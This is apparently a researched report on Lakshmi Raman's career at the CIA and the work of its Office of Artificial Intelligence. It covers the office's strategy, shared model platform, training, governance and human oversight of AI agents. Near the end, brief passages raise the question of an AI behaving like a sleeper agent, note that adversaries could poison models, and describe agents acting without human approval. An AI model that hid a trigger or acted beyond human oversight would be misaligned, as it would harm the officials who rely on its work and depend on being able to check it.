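# Lakshmi Raman's career at the CIA and the agency's Office of Artificial Intelligence

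## Raman's career before the AI post, from official biographies

Lakshmi Raman heads artificial intelligence (AI) at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Her titles are Director of Artificial Intelligence and Chief AI Officer, the US government's name for the official responsible for an agency's AI strategy and governance. She joined the CIA as a software developer in 2002 and was running its data science when she moved to the AI post.

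The CIA provides national security intelligence to senior US policymakers. It belongs to the intelligence community, the group of US government agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. *Organization*, a page on the CIA's website, lists five directorates, each covering one broad discipline, such as analysis or operations. Officers from all five work together in eleven mission centers, each focused on a region or a problem such as counterterrorism.

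The CIA needs programmers because it takes in so much material. Raman told a conference in June 2024 that to inform policymakers, "we have to go through vast amounts of data and information," MeriTalk reported. Software developers build the systems that store this material and let officers search and share it. Data scientists look for patterns in it. Calvin Andrus, who ran training for the agency's data scientists, explained in the CIA's *Telling Data Stories* (2016) that they usually write computer programs, build mathematical or statistical models of the data, and take the results to colleagues who are not data scientists.

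### One biography and its copies

Most published profiles of Raman seem to be based on a single paragraph, which appears in full in *Lakshmi Raman*, a speaker's page from the Potomac Officers Club, an organiser of conferences on government technology. According to that paragraph, Raman "entered on duty as a software developer" in 2002. She then led software projects for the CIA and the wider intelligence community, directed "large-scale data science and business analytics efforts", and promoted information sharing between the CIA and its partner agencies. The paragraph also lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Illinois and a master's in computer science from the University of Chicago. It gives no dates other than 2002 and no titles for the posts she held between developer and AI chief.

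Other profiles follow the same outline. Mitchell wrote in *Lakshmi Raman*, an award profile for the news site FedScoop, that Raman "entered as a software developer" in 2002. *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security*, Vanderbilt University's account of a speech Raman gave there in 2025, lists the developer's job, then data science, analytics and "intelligence integration", in the same order as the stock paragraph. "Entered on duty" is personnel-office language in the US government, so the CIA or Raman probably wrote the original. If so, these profiles all repeat one source, and their agreement does very little to confirm it.

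Two accounts have different wording and more detail. One is a short biography for the 2020 edition of SXSW, the technology and arts festival in Austin. The other is Raman's own account in *Spies Supercharged* (2024), an episode of the CIA's podcast, *The Langley Files*. Neither is independent, since SXSW takes its descriptions from participants and the CIA produces the podcast. But the agency has no obvious reason to misstate when it hired a programmer, and the bigger problem is that much of the official record is missing.

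Only one source puts dates on the whole career. GovConExec's *Lakshmi Raman Delivers Keynote for the POC's 5th Annual Artificial Intelligence Summit*, a promotional article for a conference in March 2024, has a list of posts by month and year. Set against the other accounts, it looks like this:

| Dates in the list | Post | Support elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| June 2002 to December 2007 | Applications developer, team lead | Potomac Officers Club: software developer from 2002 |
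| January 2008 to December 2019 | Manager | CIA podcast: a move into management, undated |
| January 2019 to April 2020 | Deputy Chief of Data Science | SXSW's *Lakshmi Raman*: same title in 2020 |
| April 2020 to November 2021 | Chief of Data Science | CIA podcast: ran data science just before the AI post |

The order of posts is credible, but the months are less reliable. Raman is unlikely to have been both "Manager" until December 2019 and Deputy Chief from January 2019, unless the first was a grade and the second a job. The simpler explanation is that December 2019 is an error for December 2018. GovConExec names no source for the list, which is formatted like an online professional profile, and the accompanying article is careless. One sentence says Raman has been Director of AI since 2002. The dates are good enough to outline her career, but not to settle questions that depend on a few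 months' difference.

### From biology to software

Of these accounts, only the same list gives the subject of Raman's first degree, biology, with dates of 1991 to 1995. The master's in computer science followed in 2001 and 2002, and the CIA job in June 2002. The list doesn't cover the six years between the degrees. Raman also said on the CIA podcast that the master's came before the agency job.

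The second degree may well have been what qualified her. The CIA's *Applications Developer*, a job advertisement online in early 2013, required a degree in computer science, computer engineering or information systems. If that rule was already in force in 2002, a biology degree alone would not have met it.

The advertisement is a better guide to Raman's first job than its date suggests, because much of the text must be older. The skills it lists include Netscape, a web browser discontinued years before 2013, and other products of the early 2000s. The developers it describes worked in teams inside the offices that handle analysis, collection and other business. They found out what the officers there needed from a system, then designed it, built a prototype, and put the finished version into use. The stated aims included reducing "information overload" and improving collaboration inside and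 outside the agency.

Much of this carries over to running AI, because an AI tool for analysts is also software that somebody has to specify, build, connect to existing databases and persuade people to use. Raman had done that work at a junior level for about five years, according to GovConExec's dates, before managing others who did it.

### The management years

The dated list describes the longest stretch of Raman's career, the twelve years from 2008, with one word, "Manager". Raman gave a little more detail on the CIA podcast. After moving into management, she led larger "enterprise IT" efforts, meaning systems for the whole organisation rather than a single office. She then led larger data science and analytics efforts, and finally ran data science across the agency.

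SXSW gives the most specific description of what the systems were for. It says Raman had spent most of her career on information retrieval, data management and knowledge management for the CIA and the intelligence community. Information retrieval means finding the relevant documents in a very large collection. Data management covers how an organisation stores and labels its data and who may see it. Knowledge management means trying to keep what staff have learned in a form their colleagues can find later.

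AI at an intelligence agency depends on all of these, though none of them is itself AI. Juliane Gallina, then the head of the CIA's digital directorate and Raman's superior, gave an example on the CIA podcast. The agency's analysts have to show the source material behind their conclusions, but a large language model, a kind of AI, generates new sentences that are hard to trace back to sources. Tracing them is partly a retrieval problem, and Raman had worked on retrieval for years.

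The CIA's *Intelligence in a Digital World* (2024) says that in 2019 the agency began to re-engineer how it handles intelligence data, so that the data would stay secure but every officer with a valid need could find it. AI systems involve the same tension between access and secrecy. Raman apparently became Deputy Chief of Data Science in the same year, although no published account connects her with the change.

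"Business analytics", in the stock biography, most likely means data analysis applied to the agency's own running. Andrus told the CIA interviewer in 2016 that the agency's data scientists might work on improving a business process as readily as on the flow of illicit goods around the world. It is less clear what Raman did in "promoting and facilitating" information sharing. She may have built shared systems, negotiated rules of access, or sat on committees. The work involved dealing with other agencies, which she still does as AI chief. GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA Adds Fourth Pillar to AI Strategy, CAIO Says* mentions regular discussions among the intelligence community's Chief AI Officers.

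### When the CIA took up AI and data science

Published accounts of Raman's remarks give two different starting dates for the CIA's AI work. *CIA's Lakshmi Raman on integrating AI with intelligence work*, a brief Digital Watch summary of a 2024 interview from TechCrunch's series on women in AI, states that the agency has used AI since around 2000, particularly for processing language, computer vision (the automatic interpretation of images) and analysing video. In the GovCIO Media & Research report, Raman dated the agency's involvement with AI and data science to "the teens", when its first data scientist began work. Both dates come from journalists' paraphrases, and the earlier one falls before Raman joined the CIA, so she cannot have known it at first hand.

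Taken literally, the two statements conflict. They make sense together if the first is about techniques and the second about a profession.

In March 2001, KDnuggets' *CIA uses of Data Mining* relayed a Reuters report on two systems at the agency. Oasis transcribed television and radio broadcasts live and distinguished between speakers. FLUENT let an analyst search in English, for "nuclear weapons" for example, and find documents in Arabic, Chinese, Russian and several other languages. Both systems processed language, which gives some independent support for dating that work to about 2000, but neither is evidence of work on computer vision or video.

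The best evidence for data science is a CIA recruitment notice, *Data Scientist*, which shows that by October 2012 the agency was openly advertising the job at every level from beginner to expert. The agency wanted people who could develop algorithms and statistical methods to find patterns in large volumes of data, and it would accept backgrounds in economics, quantitative finance or computational social science as well as computer science. The notice is consistent with a first hire in about 2012 or slightly before, but it does not establish the year.

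The CIA was working on AI before either date. An internal working group on applications of artificial intelligence first met in July 1983, according to minutes the agency released in 2010 (CIA, 1983). Members described projects already under way in their offices, including machine translation and a trial of a program called Intellect as a front end for databases. *CIA Belgelerinde Yapay Zekâ ve Erken Otomasyon* (Arslan, 2026), a history based on declassified documents, says that a CIA official attended IBM and Georgetown University's demonstration of Russian-to-English machine translation in New York in 1954. The official reported that it was promising, though the system had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of grammar. By 1971 agency documents described experiments using the perceptron, an early neural network, to recognise objects in aerial photographs. In 1983 an intelligence research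 council urged the Director of Central Intelligence to pursue AI aggressively and to include it in the programmes for fiscal year 1985.

When Raman arrived, the CIA had run AI projects for decades and had working language tools, but apparently nobody with the title of data scientist. If the agency's first data scientist started in the 2010s, then Raman directed the undated "large-scale data science" work in that decade or later, and spent her first years as a manager on software and IT. This inference is uncertain, because a biographer in the 2020s might well describe a statistics project from 2009 as data science.

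### Running data science

By early 2020 Raman was Deputy Chief of Data Science and, according to SXSW, led the agency's "Data Science cadre", its specialists in the field. She and a colleague, Jessup, were to give a talk about uncertainty at the festival, *Making Your Own Luck at CIA*. They wrote that the agency was using more data science than ever "to define normal and to find signals among a lot of noise." For example, an analyst who knows the ordinary pattern of shipping in a port has a chance of noticing when it changes.

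She then took charge of all data science at the agency, in April 2020 if GovConExec's list is right. On the CIA podcast, Raman said she was responsible for the entire data science cadre and for supplying the technology and tools its members needed. Most of them probably worked outside her office, since Andrus had told the CIA interviewer in 2016 that the agency placed its data scientists in analytic, operational and business teams, while a central hub handled things such as training. A chief of data science in that arrangement has to persuade people who report to someone else day to day to adopt common tools and standards.

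This post most resembles her current one. The Potomac Officers Club biography says she now works to "champion, orchestrate, and integrate AI activities across the organization", which again means coordinating work across units run by other people. The subject matter also overlaps. The CIA's careers page lists machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn patterns from data, among the ordinary duties of its data scientists, and notes that much of their work drives the agency's use of AI.

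Raman said on the CIA podcast that the two people who ran enterprise data science before her were women, as were the two who had followed her by March 2024. She did not name them. If she was deputy chief until April 2020, she presumably worked under at least one of her predecessors. According to Digital Watch, she credits her success to women role models at a historically male-dominated agency. Her podcast remark also suggests that the post changes hands quickly. Two people succeeded her in under two and a half years, about the same pace as her own tenure, which lasted nineteen months according to the dated list. Raman left the post when Jennifer Ewbank, who led the digital directorate before Gallina, selected her as Director of AI.

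## When Raman became Director of AI, from dated statements

Raman, whom Ewbank chose for the job, probably became Director of AI between November 2021 and January 2022. This is an estimate because the CIA does not seem to have announced the appointment, and the dates people later gave span two years.

Four statements indicate when Raman became Director of AI. She made one herself on the CIA podcast in March 2024. Another is in GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA, Treasury CAIOs Talk Leadership, Governance Priorities*, which covers a conference in Reston, Virginia. That report is undated but probably from 2024. The third is in GovConExec's list of her posts. The fourth is in GovCon Wire's *CIA's Lakshmi Raman*, a 2023 trade news report on a speech she gave that February.

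| Date given | What began then | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | Raman's leadership of "a small office" for AI | GovCIO Media & Research |
| January 2021 | The office that Raman now leads | CIA podcast |
| November 2021 | Raman's time as Director of AI | GovConExec |
| January 2022 | The position of director of AI | GovCon Wire |

Several of these dates could be right, because they do not all refer to the same event. An office can exist before its current head arrives, and an agency can choose someone for a job before the job formally exists.

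### The appointment

January 2020 is the least credible start date. GovCIO Media & Research quoted Raman as saying "I started in January [2020] leading a small office", and the brackets mean an editor supplied the year. The reporter also dates the AI department and Raman's role to 2020, but that could easily be the same guess. Her known job at the time was deputy chief of data science. She could have run a small AI team alongside that job, but no other account mentions one.

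November 2021 and January 2022 are compatible, since Ewbank could have selected Raman in November for a position created in January. GovConExec's list could also be off by two months, which would not be surprising, since its account of her years as a manager is also muddled. GovCon Wire's date has the advantage of being reported soonest, about a year after the event, while Raman recorded the podcast two years after it.

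Raman was certainly in the job by spring 2022. Federal News Network quoted her as "chief of AI at the CIA" at an intelligence industry symposium on April 11. The article gives no year, but it describes a plan that Congress requested in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2022 as due the following March. She was also still gathering support for an AI strategy that the CIA's director signed in July 2022, which rules out April 2023.

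The CIA may not have had a Director of AI in the summer of 2021, though the evidence is weak. The Washington Times (2021) covered an event that July at which intelligence officials discussed AI. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery and maps, sent its director of artificial intelligence, automation and augmentation, while the CIA sent Neal Higgins, the second-in-command of its digital directorate. An AI director would have been the obvious choice, but agencies also choose speakers based on availability.

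According to GovCon Wire (2025), Ewbank ran the digital directorate for more than four years and left the CIA in January 2024, so she could have selected Raman on any of the dates in the table.

### The office

The office's founding is harder to date. Raman said on the podcast, "I lead an office that stood up in January 2021", meaning that it was set up then, but she did not say she had led it from the start. Perhaps a small team formed in January 2021, led by someone else or by Raman part-time, and became a formal office with a full-time director a year later. If so, every date in the table is right except the editor's 2020.

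The account of Raman's former deputy, Kyle Rector, makes this less likely. *Building a Framework for AI in Intelligence Tradecraft*, an article from AFCEA, a professional association for defence and intelligence technology, reported that Rector had been deputy director for about two years and had helped set up the office during his first year. The article is undated, but it treats the October 2023 executive order on AI as recent, mentions meetings with companies "last December and January", and refers to an upcoming fiscal year starting in October, so it must be from the spring or summer of 2024. Rector therefore became deputy in about the first half of 2022, and the office took shape in 2022 or early 2023.

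"About two years" is imprecise, so Rector might have started in January 2022, but January 2021 is very unlikely. The earlier date can be right only if by standing up the office he meant hiring staff and writing procedures for an office that already existed on paper. That is possible, since people use the phrase loosely. Rector had moved to the CIA from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the intelligence community, and first worked on the CIA's data science programme. Raman may well have been in charge of data science at the time. If so, he probably followed her to the AI office.

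The timing of the AI strategy also favours 2022. GovCon Wire reported that the new director's first task was to write one, and Raman told the audience in Reston that a strategy had to come first. It was signed about six months after the office opened if that was in January 2022, or eighteen months after if it was in January 2021. Government strategies sometimes take eighteen months, but Federal News Network reported that in April 2022 Raman was still describing this one as work in progress and wanted everyone from collection and analysis to legal and finance "to feel a part of this strategy".

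However, Federal News Network wrote in the same report that the CIA was "updating" its AI strategy, which implies that an older one existed. A small team of the kind that Raman's 2021 date would require may have been responsible for the older strategy, but it could equally have been the data science leadership or the digital directorate as a whole.

Raman said "January" both in Reston and on the podcast, and GovCon Wire's report also gives January. The simplest explanation is that all three refer to January 2022 and that Raman got the year wrong on the podcast, since it is easy to remember the month one started a job but not the year. However, the CIA produced the podcast and had weeks to catch a mistake before releasing it. January 2022 is still the better guess for both the office's founding and Raman's appointment as director, but only a published founding document could rule out a smaller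 beginning for the office in 2021.

### Director, chief and Chief AI Officer

Accounts give Raman different titles, but most of the differences mean little, because journalists often shorten a title or turn it into a description. "Chief of AI", from April 2022, is probably an example, and so is "AI chief", which The Washington Times (2025) used when she spoke at Vanderbilt University three years later. GovCon Wire was calling her "director of AI" by February 2023.

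The only real change is the addition of the title "Chief AI Officer". Its earliest firmly dated use is on the CIA's page for the podcast episode, released on March 28, 2024. The conversation took place somewhat earlier, since Raman referred to the October 2023 executive order as three months old. The hosts introduced her as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer, and later in the episode she said that Ewbank had selected her to be "the Director of Artificial Intelligence here at the Agency".

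Raman kept the title Director of AI after also becoming Chief AI Officer. In May 2024, Bennet (2024) called her Chief AI Officer in *CIA Artificial Intelligence Chief Lakshmi Raman Talks Leveraging Tech*, and the next month FedScoop called her "director of AI". In May 2025, Vanderbilt University gave her title as "Director, Office of Artificial Intelligence". The report from Reston gives both titles together. She appears to have held the same job since the start and to have gained a second title for it when the White House began requiring agencies to appoint Chief AI Officers.

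The more puzzling title, "Director of Artificial Intelligence Innovation", appears in the Potomac Officers Club biography from which most profiles of Raman derive. A nearly identical copy on another Potomac Officers Club page has "Director of Artificial Intelligence" instead. Neither copy is dated, and no dated source uses the longer title, so the sources don't show that it came first, in the office's early days. The extra word may be a slip by somebody thinking of the Directorate of Digital Innovation, the division to which the AI office belonged.

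It is also unclear when the office got its name. Raman spoke of "an office" on the podcast and "a small office" in Reston. The AFCEA article gives Rector's title as deputy director of the Office of Artificial Intelligence, so the full name was in use by mid-2024. The office may have had that name from the start or begun under another.

### Was she the first?

Raman was probably the CIA's first Director of AI, although nobody seems to have said so in print. If GovCon Wire is right that the agency created the position in January 2022, a predecessor would have had to take and leave the job before Raman's appearance that April. GovConExec's date of November 2021 leaves no gap for a predecessor. The report from Reston also describes the AI department and Raman's role as starting together, whichever year is correct.

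If the office did open in January 2021, it is more plausible that Raman had a predecessor, because someone else could have run it for ten months while she was still chief of data science. That person might have had a different title, and Raman would then be the first Director of AI but not the first head of the office. No predecessor has been identified.

It is a little odd that the CIA has never called Raman its first Director of AI, because it gave a colleague that kind of label at almost the same time. In *CIA Names First Chief Technology Officer* (2022), a press release published on April 29, the agency's director, William Burns, announced the appointment of Nand Mulchandani as its "first-ever" Chief Technology Officer. In 2024 the podcast hosts also called Mulchandani the agency's first Chief Technology Officer, but moments later they introduced Raman without any such label.

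This should not count for much against her. Mulchandani was an outsider with a public reputation, and Burns announced his appointment personally. Raman was already a CIA officer, and the head of a directorate had moved her from one internal job to another. An agency that keeps most of its staff secret has little reason to issue a press release about such a move.

Her podcast remark about the women who ran data science before and after her also doesn't show whether anyone ran AI before her. She was giving examples of women in technology jobs at the CIA, so she would not have mentioned a man who had run AI before her.

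There is less doubt about the second title, "Chief AI Officer", which Raman is very likely the first person at the CIA to hold. The title spread through the US government only when the White House began to require it, and by then she had been running AI at the agency for about two years.

### Whether she still holds the post

Raman's last firmly dated appearance was on June 10, 2025, when she spoke at an Amazon Web Services conference in Washington. FedScoop covered the event, as did GovCIO Media & Research's *CIA's Future Relies on Human-AI Collaboration, CAIO Says*, which gave her title as Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer. By then she had been in the job for about three and a half years, much longer than she spent as chief of data science.

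A GovCIO Media & Research report on a workshop where Raman announced an addition to the AI strategy seems to be later than that. It gives her title as "CIA AI Director and Chief AI Officer". The report is undated, so it can't extend her known tenure by a definite amount.

Her deputy has since changed. Potomac Officers Club's *Israel Soong*, a speaker's biography that was online by November 2025, lists Soong as deputy director of the AI office. An undated MeriTalk report on a webinar about the CIA's use of AI also quotes him as deputy director. Soong speaking for the office is only weak evidence that the director's job was vacant, because Rector gave the same kind of interview in 2024, when Raman was clearly director, and Soong's title was deputy director, not acting director.

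As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published report of Raman's departure or of a successor. The most likely place for one is the CIA's account of its 2026 reorganisation, which replaced the directorate that had housed the AI office. Ratcliffe (2026), the CIA's current director, described the change and spoke at some length about AI in a June 30 speech, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit*. He mentioned neither Raman nor the AI office, but little can be inferred from the omission because he named no other serving CIA officer.

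The CIA might not announce a change. The press releases on its *News and Stories* page from September 2025 to February 2026 covered the nomination and arrival of a new general counsel, a post that needs Senate confirmation, but none concerned the AI office. Other intelligence agencies are similarly reticent. *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) relayed a report that the National Security Agency had chosen directors for its new mission centers, one of which focuses on AI, without publicly naming them.

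Raman's appointment did not require an announcement, and neither would a successor's. However, she spoke in public every year from 2022 to 2025, and a new AI chief would probably have appeared at a conference before long. She most likely still holds the post, but her last firmly dated appearance was nearly eighteen months ago.

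## What the AI office does, as its leaders describe it

Raman's office writes the CIA's AI strategy, supplies AI models to the rest of the agency, trains officers to use them and helps set the rules. Most of what the public knows about this work comes from Raman and her two known deputies, Rector and Soong, speaking at conferences or to trade journalists. Because they chose what to disclose and outsiders cannot inspect the classified systems, their accounts are better evidence of the office's aims than of its results.

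### The three original pillars

The strategy that the CIA's director signed in July 2022 had three "pillars". The first is "AI as an intelligence topic". Raman said on the CIA podcast that this means collecting and analysing information about how adversaries use AI and how they plan to use it. AI here is a subject of study, like a foreign missile programme, and an analyst could work on it without using any AI.

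In February 2023 Raman named China, Iran and Russia as the main competitors, GovCon Wire reported, and warned that cheaper AI was also reaching smaller governments and non-state groups. By April 2025 she was calling China the primary competitor, according to Vanderbilt University. She said that "Chinese models have closed the quality gap" and that China led in AI publications and patents, and she pointed to Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics on the field. These public measures of research and commercial products reveal little about how China's intelligence services use AI, which is presumably what work under the first pillar is meant to uncover.

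On the podcast, Raman cited hostile uses of AI such as fake video and audio that manipulate public opinion, more convincing phishing emails, and language models adapted to write malicious software. At Vanderbilt she added surveillance and AI-assisted drug production. She also expects AI to help defenders, since a model that finds patterns in large amounts of data can help detect a cyberattack.

The second pillar, "AI as a mission enabler", is the CIA's own use of AI. Raman said on the podcast that it covered both "mission and business", and her examples of what AI could do ranged from processing intelligence to finance and customer service.

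The third pillar, governance and evaluation, covers how the agency decides which AI tools to adopt and who is responsible for them. In her 2023 speech, Raman said AI systems should use lawfully obtained data, avoid "undesired bias" and leave room for human judgement at appropriate stages. She also wanted developers to document each model's purpose and limits.

### The fourth pillar

Raman later announced a fourth pillar, direct support for the CIA's core missions. GovCIO Media & Research listed those missions as analysis, intelligence collection, counterintelligence (work against foreign spies) and covert action, in which the US tries to influence events abroad while hiding its role.

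Raman announced the fourth pillar at a workshop that GovEvents' *AI Building Blocks Workshop* (2025) dates to June 17, 2025. This is her latest dated appearance, a week after the Amazon Web Services conference. She had described three pillars at Vanderbilt on April 11, so the CIA probably added the fourth in the two months between, unless it had done so earlier without announcing it.

It is unclear what the new pillar added, because the second one already covered the mission. GovCIO Media & Research's summary of the second pillar mentions only improving internal operations, which is narrower than Raman's 2024 description. The CIA may have split the old pillar into one for general efficiency and one for intelligence work.

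Raman described the change as a move from "democratization" to "commoditization". Democratization meant giving data scientists and developers easy access to AI. Commoditization means having it "available all the time" in the software officers use every day.

### The catalogue and the shared platform

Large AI models need a lot of computing power, which costs money. Rector gave AFCEA the example of an analyst who wants a language model to summarise a group of articles. He did not think the analyst should need thousands of dollars on hand to run it, and he said the AI office was working on a two-part solution.

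The office has a catalogue called the "data and model exchange", which holds AI models and the datasets for training them. Each model's entry explains what the model does, how its developers made it, and when and how to use it. A team that needs a program to recognise vehicles in photographs, for instance, could look for one there before building its own. Rector said that the catalogue runs on the intelligence community's classified cloud and that the office designed it for sharing models between agencies. In a March 2024 speech covered in GovConWire's *How the CIA Is Democratizing AI Access*, Raman called it the first of its kind for the intelligence community. Outsiders cannot know how many models it holds or how often people reuse them.

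The other part, "models as a service", is a platform that runs the models. A data science team installs a model once, and developers elsewhere in the agency connect their own applications to it. When an officer asks one of those applications for a summary, it sends the text to the platform, where the model processes it, and then shows the officer the result. Several teams can share one installation and its cost, and an update to the model reaches all of them.

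In March 2024 Raman said this platform was still "under active development". A few months later Rector said it was running on the CIA's internal data science networks, and he expected to offer it to other agencies in the fiscal year starting that October. The CIA may have since done so, as the Washington Times (2025) reported from Raman's Vanderbilt speech that the agency had made various services available across the intelligence community, but the article did not identify them.

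Raman's and Rector's descriptions match almost word for word in places. Each said "I cannot stress enough" how important it was to get governance right, and they described the platform's benefits in nearly the same sentence. They probably worked from the same prepared text, so Rector's interview does not independently confirm Raman's speech.

### Training

The AI Learning Center, the CIA's internal school for AI, existed by February 2023, when Raman mentioned it in her speech. Her office helped set it up and also formed partnerships with universities, according to Vanderbilt University. Raman wants training to reach everyone from the general workforce to senior leaders. Officers need to know how to work with the tools, and Rector said leaders need enough context to decide where AI belongs among the agency's priorities.

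Rector also acknowledged that many employees find AI frightening and worry that it will put them out of work. At a January 2026 event covered by ClearanceJobs' *What AI Looks Like Inside the CIA* (2026), Soong said the greatest barriers to AI at the agency were culture and talent, not technology. The agency now awards an AI learning badge, and Soong has said that its AI literacy programme has reached thousands of officers. That figure measures attendance, and the office's leaders have said little about what the courses teach or whether people work differently afterwards.

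### Governance and testing

Raman said in the March 2024 speech that the CIA set up an AI governance council in 2023. Its members come from across the agency. According to Rector, the council gives a range of people a say in decisions about AI and looks for gaps in the agency's programmes.

It is unclear how much authority the council has. More than two years after the council was created, ClearanceJobs reported that Soong described "a push toward formal governance mechanisms", including an AI governance board and a roadmap for AI risks. The board may be the council under another name. If it is a new body, the council may have been more a place for discussion than for making decisions.

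Rector said the office was putting in place "robust technical evaluations", along with methods and policies for testing algorithms and AI platforms before anyone uses them. The office also works with the CIA's Office of Privacy and Civil Liberties and with AI offices in other agencies. Rector did not explain what standard a model must meet to pass or give an example of one that failed, so it is hard to tell whether the tests keep any models out of use or are mostly a formality.

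Officials must approve the security of a new computer system before the CIA can use it. In June 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research, Raman explained how the agency was also using AI to shorten this process while keeping people involved. "We certainly don't want to be slowed down by an accreditation process," she said.

### From a pile of reports to a judgement

Suppose an analyst who follows a foreign country arrives in the morning to several hundred new reports and news articles, many in a language she reads slowly. CIA leaders' public remarks cover most of the steps in such a case, though no leader seems to have described one publicly from start to finish.

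One task is triage, or sorting material by importance. Raman called this "a huge part of what we have to do" in MeriTalk's *CIA Leaning on AI for Data Triage, Open Source Collection*. A model can rank documents and group those about the same event. The CIA's FLUENT search system showed in 2001 that foreign languages need not be an obstacle.

Next, the model summarises the material. For public and commercially available material, the analyst could use Osiris, a generative AI tool that the CIA developed. Osiris writes annotated summaries, and its chatbot lets the analyst ask follow-up questions. Fortune (2024) reported that thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it. Raman's office may not have built Osiris. She credited a tool for commercially available information to the CIA's Open Source Enterprise, while Rector attributed a similar-sounding one to a centre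 under the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

Osiris handles only unclassified data, so the analyst would need another tool for secret reports. In May 2024 Mulchandani, the CIA's Chief Technology Officer, would not tell Fortune whether the agency used generative AI for anything major on classified networks. By April 2025 Raman had said publicly that it had such tools on its top secret systems. They summarised, helped with searches, and suggested "counter-assumptions", or reasons why an analyst's argument might be wrong.

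The analyst then has to go back to the original documents to source her conclusions, and judge whether the sources are reliable, what the events mean and how confident to be. A model can also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, which Raman gave in June 2025 as another reason for a human check.

Retrieval-augmented generation, which Soong says the agency is building into analysts' daily work, helps with the sourcing. The software searches a collection for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them, so the analyst can look up those passages. This makes the answer easier to check, but analysts still need to check it because the model can misread a passage.

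However, a person reviewing the model's output cannot catch every mistake. If the model ranks an important report near the bottom of the pile, the analyst may never open it, and nothing in the summary will show that it is missing. AI saves the most reading in triage, which is also the step where the analyst has the least chance of noticing an error. The CIA could measure how often the model ranks important reports too low by having people read a sample of the low-ranked ones. It may well do so, but the office's leaders have not published any results.

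### Human-machine teaming and AI agents

Raman uses the term "human-machine teaming" for a division of labour in which AI processes the material and a person judges and decides. In June 2025 she gave an example from cybersecurity, where analysts have traditionally searched network data by hand for suspicious internet addresses to block. AI could do the searching, but she thought human judgement was especially important when a system was about to act, such as by blocking a connection.

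AI agents make this arrangement harder to maintain. An agent is an AI program that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, using databases and other software. It saves little time if a person has to approve every step, but without that approval it makes decisions itself. According to FedScoop's *The most exciting AI trend for the CIA?* (2025), Raman was enthusiastic about agents but stopped short of connecting them to intelligence missions. She also said officers would need to be able to trust and understand them.

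Her deputy, Soong, went further early the next year. MeriTalk reported that he imagined a possible future with "teams of CIA officers managing teams of AI agents", in which AI would identify gaps in the agency's intelligence and devise ways to fill them. At the January event he had still insisted on keeping a human in the loop at the most critical points, a weaker requirement than having one at every point.

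In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described it as written with no human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says more cautiously only that AI generated it, and quotes Ellis saying that future AI coworkers "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The report is consistent with Raman's principle if an officer reviewed it before anyone relied on it; otherwise the CIA has made at least one exception. Neither the report nor the procedure behind it is public.

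At Vanderbilt, Raman said it was unclear when artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities, would arrive or how it would affect national security. The university's vice provost, Padma Raghavan, asked whether an AI system could behave like a sleeper agent, a spy who lives unnoticed until called upon. Raman replied, "We don't know," and called it "a known unknown".

### Privacy, bias and oversight

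Raman's 2024 TechCrunch interview drew attention to objections to the CIA's use of AI. Li, writing for the technology news site BTW Media that July, listed concerns about privacy, oversight and possible bias. The most specific complaint was that the CIA keeps a secret store of data that includes information on US citizens. Li's article does not establish that the agency uses AI on this data. The worry is still understandable, because a collection too large for people to read reveals much more once a machine can search and summarise it.

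Fortune raised a different privacy problem: a model may contain sensitive personal data that the officer using it has no authority to see. Ordinary access controls restrict who can open a document, but a model trained on that document might reproduce part of it for someone without access. Adversaries might also steal a model, or "poison" it by corrupting the data it learns from.

According to Li, Raman said in the interview that users of AI have to consider ethics and liability. She had said more about this on the CIA podcast a few months earlier, when a host asked whether privacy rules put the US at a disadvantage against less scrupulous rivals. Raman argued that respect for privacy and civil liberties was an advantage, even a "superpower". She said responsible development would benefit society and would also make the technology work as intended, because training models without bias helps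 make their output sound.

This is a reasonable answer on bias, because an intelligence agency has its own motive to remove it. A model that systematically misjudges some group of people will produce bad intelligence. The answer is much less convincing on privacy. A system that searches Americans' personal data could be perfectly accurate and still intrude on them, so their privacy depends on enforced legal limits rather than on the CIA's interest in accuracy.

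On the podcast, Raman mentioned outside rules as well as internal governance, including the October 2023 executive order on AI and a then-forthcoming memorandum on AI in national security. Such rules can change with the administration, and President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025. Congress's intelligence committees can examine classified programmes, but they do much of that work in secret, so members of the public who share Li's concerns largely have to trust that the CIA complies.

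### How widely the CIA uses AI

In the most recent account of the scale of the agency's AI work, reported by MeriTalk, Soong said the CIA had hundreds of AI projects under way, a chatbot in service, and agreements with four major cloud providers to supply the most advanced models. He said the agency could in some cases offer users a new model within seven to ten days of its release.

He was speaking at a Federal News Network webinar on a Tuesday, almost certainly February 24, 2026. GovEvents' *Federal Executive Forum* (2026) lists him for that date. The *Federal Executive Forum* page from DataRobot, a company on the panel, also names him as a speaker.

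"Hundreds of projects" could include anything from a two-person experiment to a system the whole agency depends on, and a high count isn't necessarily a sign of success. Larry Taxson, a CIA executive responsible for delivering digital systems, warned at the January event that the agency could not afford a thousand custom tools that do nearly the same thing. Easier access to AI makes such duplication more likely, and Soong told the webinar that the next phase would involve eliminating redundancies. His approach is to let teams experiment close to their own work and then move the successful tools onto shared platforms.

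The figure of seven to ten days is more informative. Taxson warned companies that software that runs on ordinary networks may not work on classified ones that have no connection to the internet. MeriTalk's article does not specify whether Soong meant classified networks. If so, the agency has become very quick at moving models onto them.

Such speed also leaves little time for the testing that Rector described. Perhaps the CIA tests new versions of familiar models lightly, or receives some of them before their public release. It may also accept more risk than it used to. The agency's director said in a June speech that "we have to move fast" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

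There are no published figures for the benefits. In June 2025 Raman spoke of "measurable increases in productivity" without giving the measurements. Soong wants officers to spend 80% of their time thinking critically about intelligence, but he did not say how much of their time they spend on it now.

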